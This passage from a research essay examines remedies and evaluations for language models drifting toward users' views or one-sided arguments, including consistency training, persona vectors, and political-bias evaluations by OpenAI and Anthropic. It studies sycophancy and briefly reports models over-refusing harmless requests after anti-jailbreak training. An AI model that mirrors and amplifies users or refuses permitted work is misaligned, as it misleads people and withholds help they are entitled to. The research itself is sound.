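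Consistency training assumes that the model's answer to the plain prompt is good and that the text added in the second version is irrelevant. Both assumptions are doubtful for the plastics ban. If the model's baseline of 65 comes from a bias in its training, consistency training will preserve that bias. And if the added text contains ten arguments, the model will learn to ignore arguments. A better pair of prompts would include the same ten arguments in both versions and add "I support the ban" to only one. The model could then learn to ignore the user's preference and still respond to the arguments.

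Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much, and their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suggest how. Consistency training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also became considerably more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely looked dangerous.

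### Keeping the assistant in character

Role completion calls for a different remedy, because the model may judge the arguments and the user correctly and still answer as a campaigner. The activation limit that Lu and colleagues developed acts while the model is running. If $h$ is the model's internal activity, $v$ a direction of length 1 pointing toward the Assistant and $\tau$ the lowest normal value, the method replaces $h$ with

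$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

The limit's added term is zero while the model stays in character. Lu and colleagues' results support using the limit against assigned personas, but it might never take effect during political drift.

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), targets individual traits. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of answers is the persona vector for that trait. Subtracting the vector while the model answers weakens the trait but can also make the model less capable, so they tried adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the training data shift the weights less toward it. In tests on two small models, this limited unwanted changes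 in character with less harm to general ability.

They also used the vectors to find training examples that would push a model toward a trait, which could help screen one-sided documents. For the plastics question, a researcher could build a zealotry vector by contrasting answers that support a policy mildly with answers that support the same policy fanatically. If the answers supported different policies, the vector might also capture support for the ban. Subtracting the vector would then make the model less supportive, whether or not zealotry had caused its shift.

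Some tasks also require the model to adopt a role strongly. A user who asks for a campaign speech, for example, doesn't want the Assistant's balanced opinion. Developers would have to preserve the model's ability to write the speech while preventing the speech from changing its answer to a later, ordinary question. A test could request the speech and then ask the question.

### The danger of moving too little

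Most of these remedies sometimes reward a model for keeping its position, and the model can learn to keep it even when it should change it. The instructions against sycophancy that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested had this side effect, and so did adjusting the internal activity of two small models. The drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following reliable sources, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for the small open ones. The researchers call for evaluations that measure both.

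Such an evaluation should not simply average the errors. In the beach-litter example, a reader should move from 60% to 92% after five independent arguments, but not at all after a list that a campaigner would have written either way. Here is how four kinds of model would do:

| Model | After the campaigner's list | After independent arguments | Average error | Difference between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
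| Never moves | 60% | 60% | 16 points | 0 |
| Believes every argument | 92% | 92% | 16 points | 0 |
| Always moves halfway | 76% | 76% | 16 points | 0 |
| Weighs the source | 60% | 92% | 0 | 32 points |

The first three models have the same average error, although a test of resistance alone would give the highest rank to the one that never moves. The difference between the two answers shows that none of the three takes the source into account. An evaluation could report this difference along with the error in each condition, much as Huang and colleagues compared copied and new reports.

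A model might also learn to dismiss whatever follows a word like "campaigner", so the test should include campaigners who present excellent evidence, such as a valid proof or a calculation that the model can check. It should also include lists with no stated source, where the model has to detect without such a cue that one side is missing.

### Pulling every question to the middle

Training for balance can cause the opposite error. The evidence on whether vaccines cause autism is overwhelmingly on one side, so a model that answers 50 out of 100 is badly wrong. A developer who trained toward equal numbers of arguments for and against on every topic would teach the model this answer. The target works better when experts first decide whether the two sides have comparable evidence. When they don't, training should reward the model for moving to an extreme after good arguments.

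Two company evaluations show how difficult this is to measure. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording for each topic that ranged from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and "user escalation", which means mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance.

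OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. User escalation, which measures whether the answer amplifies what the user said, is the closest thing to overshoot in either evaluation. But it concerns the answer's language, and a forceful answer can state a moderate position.

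Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy. A grader compared the two answers for depth, quality and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

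This comparison is good at detecting favouritism, but a model that exaggerated both sides equally would still score well. A separate measure counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views, which was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also said it rewarded Claude during training for traits such as giving answers that don't identify it as liberal or conservative. That could discourage the model from drifting toward the user's views, but it could also encourage false balance on factual questions that divide the parties.

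Used together, OpenAI's range of wordings could show whether answers become more extreme as prompts become more charged, and Anthropic's pairs could show whether this happens equally on both sides. Neither evaluation compares the position in an answer with the position in the prompt on a common scale. Having people rate both on such a scale would allow a direct test for overshoot, and questions with a known answer would show whether a model achieves balance by defaulting to a middle position.

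### Fine-tuning on one-sided documents

One-sided text can also enter a model through training. This changes the weights, so starting a new conversation doesn't undo the effect. Metales and colleagues cite an experiment by Churina and colleagues (2025), who continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on text containing false claims. More of the models' beliefs flipped as the share of such text increased. This shows that training can persuade a model, but counting beliefs that flip from true to false doesn't measure how far an opinion would move on a graded scale.

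Metales and colleagues tested a safeguard for a model that keeps learning from the news. A second model judged whether to accept each claim before the first model learned it. In a simulated news stream, showing the judge only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. But the safeguard failed when separate outlets coordinated on the same lie without copying one another. It would also fail to filter out a large collection of original essays for a plastics ban, because the essays aren't copies of one another.

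Fine-tuning may move a model only as far as the position in its training documents, because training to predict text rewards the model for matching how often each continuation occurs. A model trained on text by mild supporters of a ban should therefore learn to write like them. Overshoot becomes more likely if the model draws a broader conclusion about its own character and applies it to questions the documents don't cover.

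*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides evidence for that kind of generalization. Its models trained on reactions that reflected either a positive or a negative belief about worth, connection or competence. Models trained on the negative belief about competence later answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often than those trained on the positive one, depending on the model and training run. The disposition they had learned carried over to other behaviour. But because the comparison is between two opposite kinds of training, it doesn't show that either model went further than its training text.

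Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether training on one-sided documents makes a model's views more extreme than those documents. Researchers could train one copy of a model on several hundred essays that human readers rate at +1 on the plastics ban, a second copy on a balanced set, and a third on essays about gardening. All three would then rate the ban many times in new conversations, along with policies the essays never mention. If the first copy averaged +2 on the ban and the other two stayed near their baseline, the first would have overshot its documents. The original model should also rate the ban after reading a sample of the same essays in its context. If it averaged +1, the overshoot would come from something specific to training, and filtering what users paste into a conversation would not prevent it.
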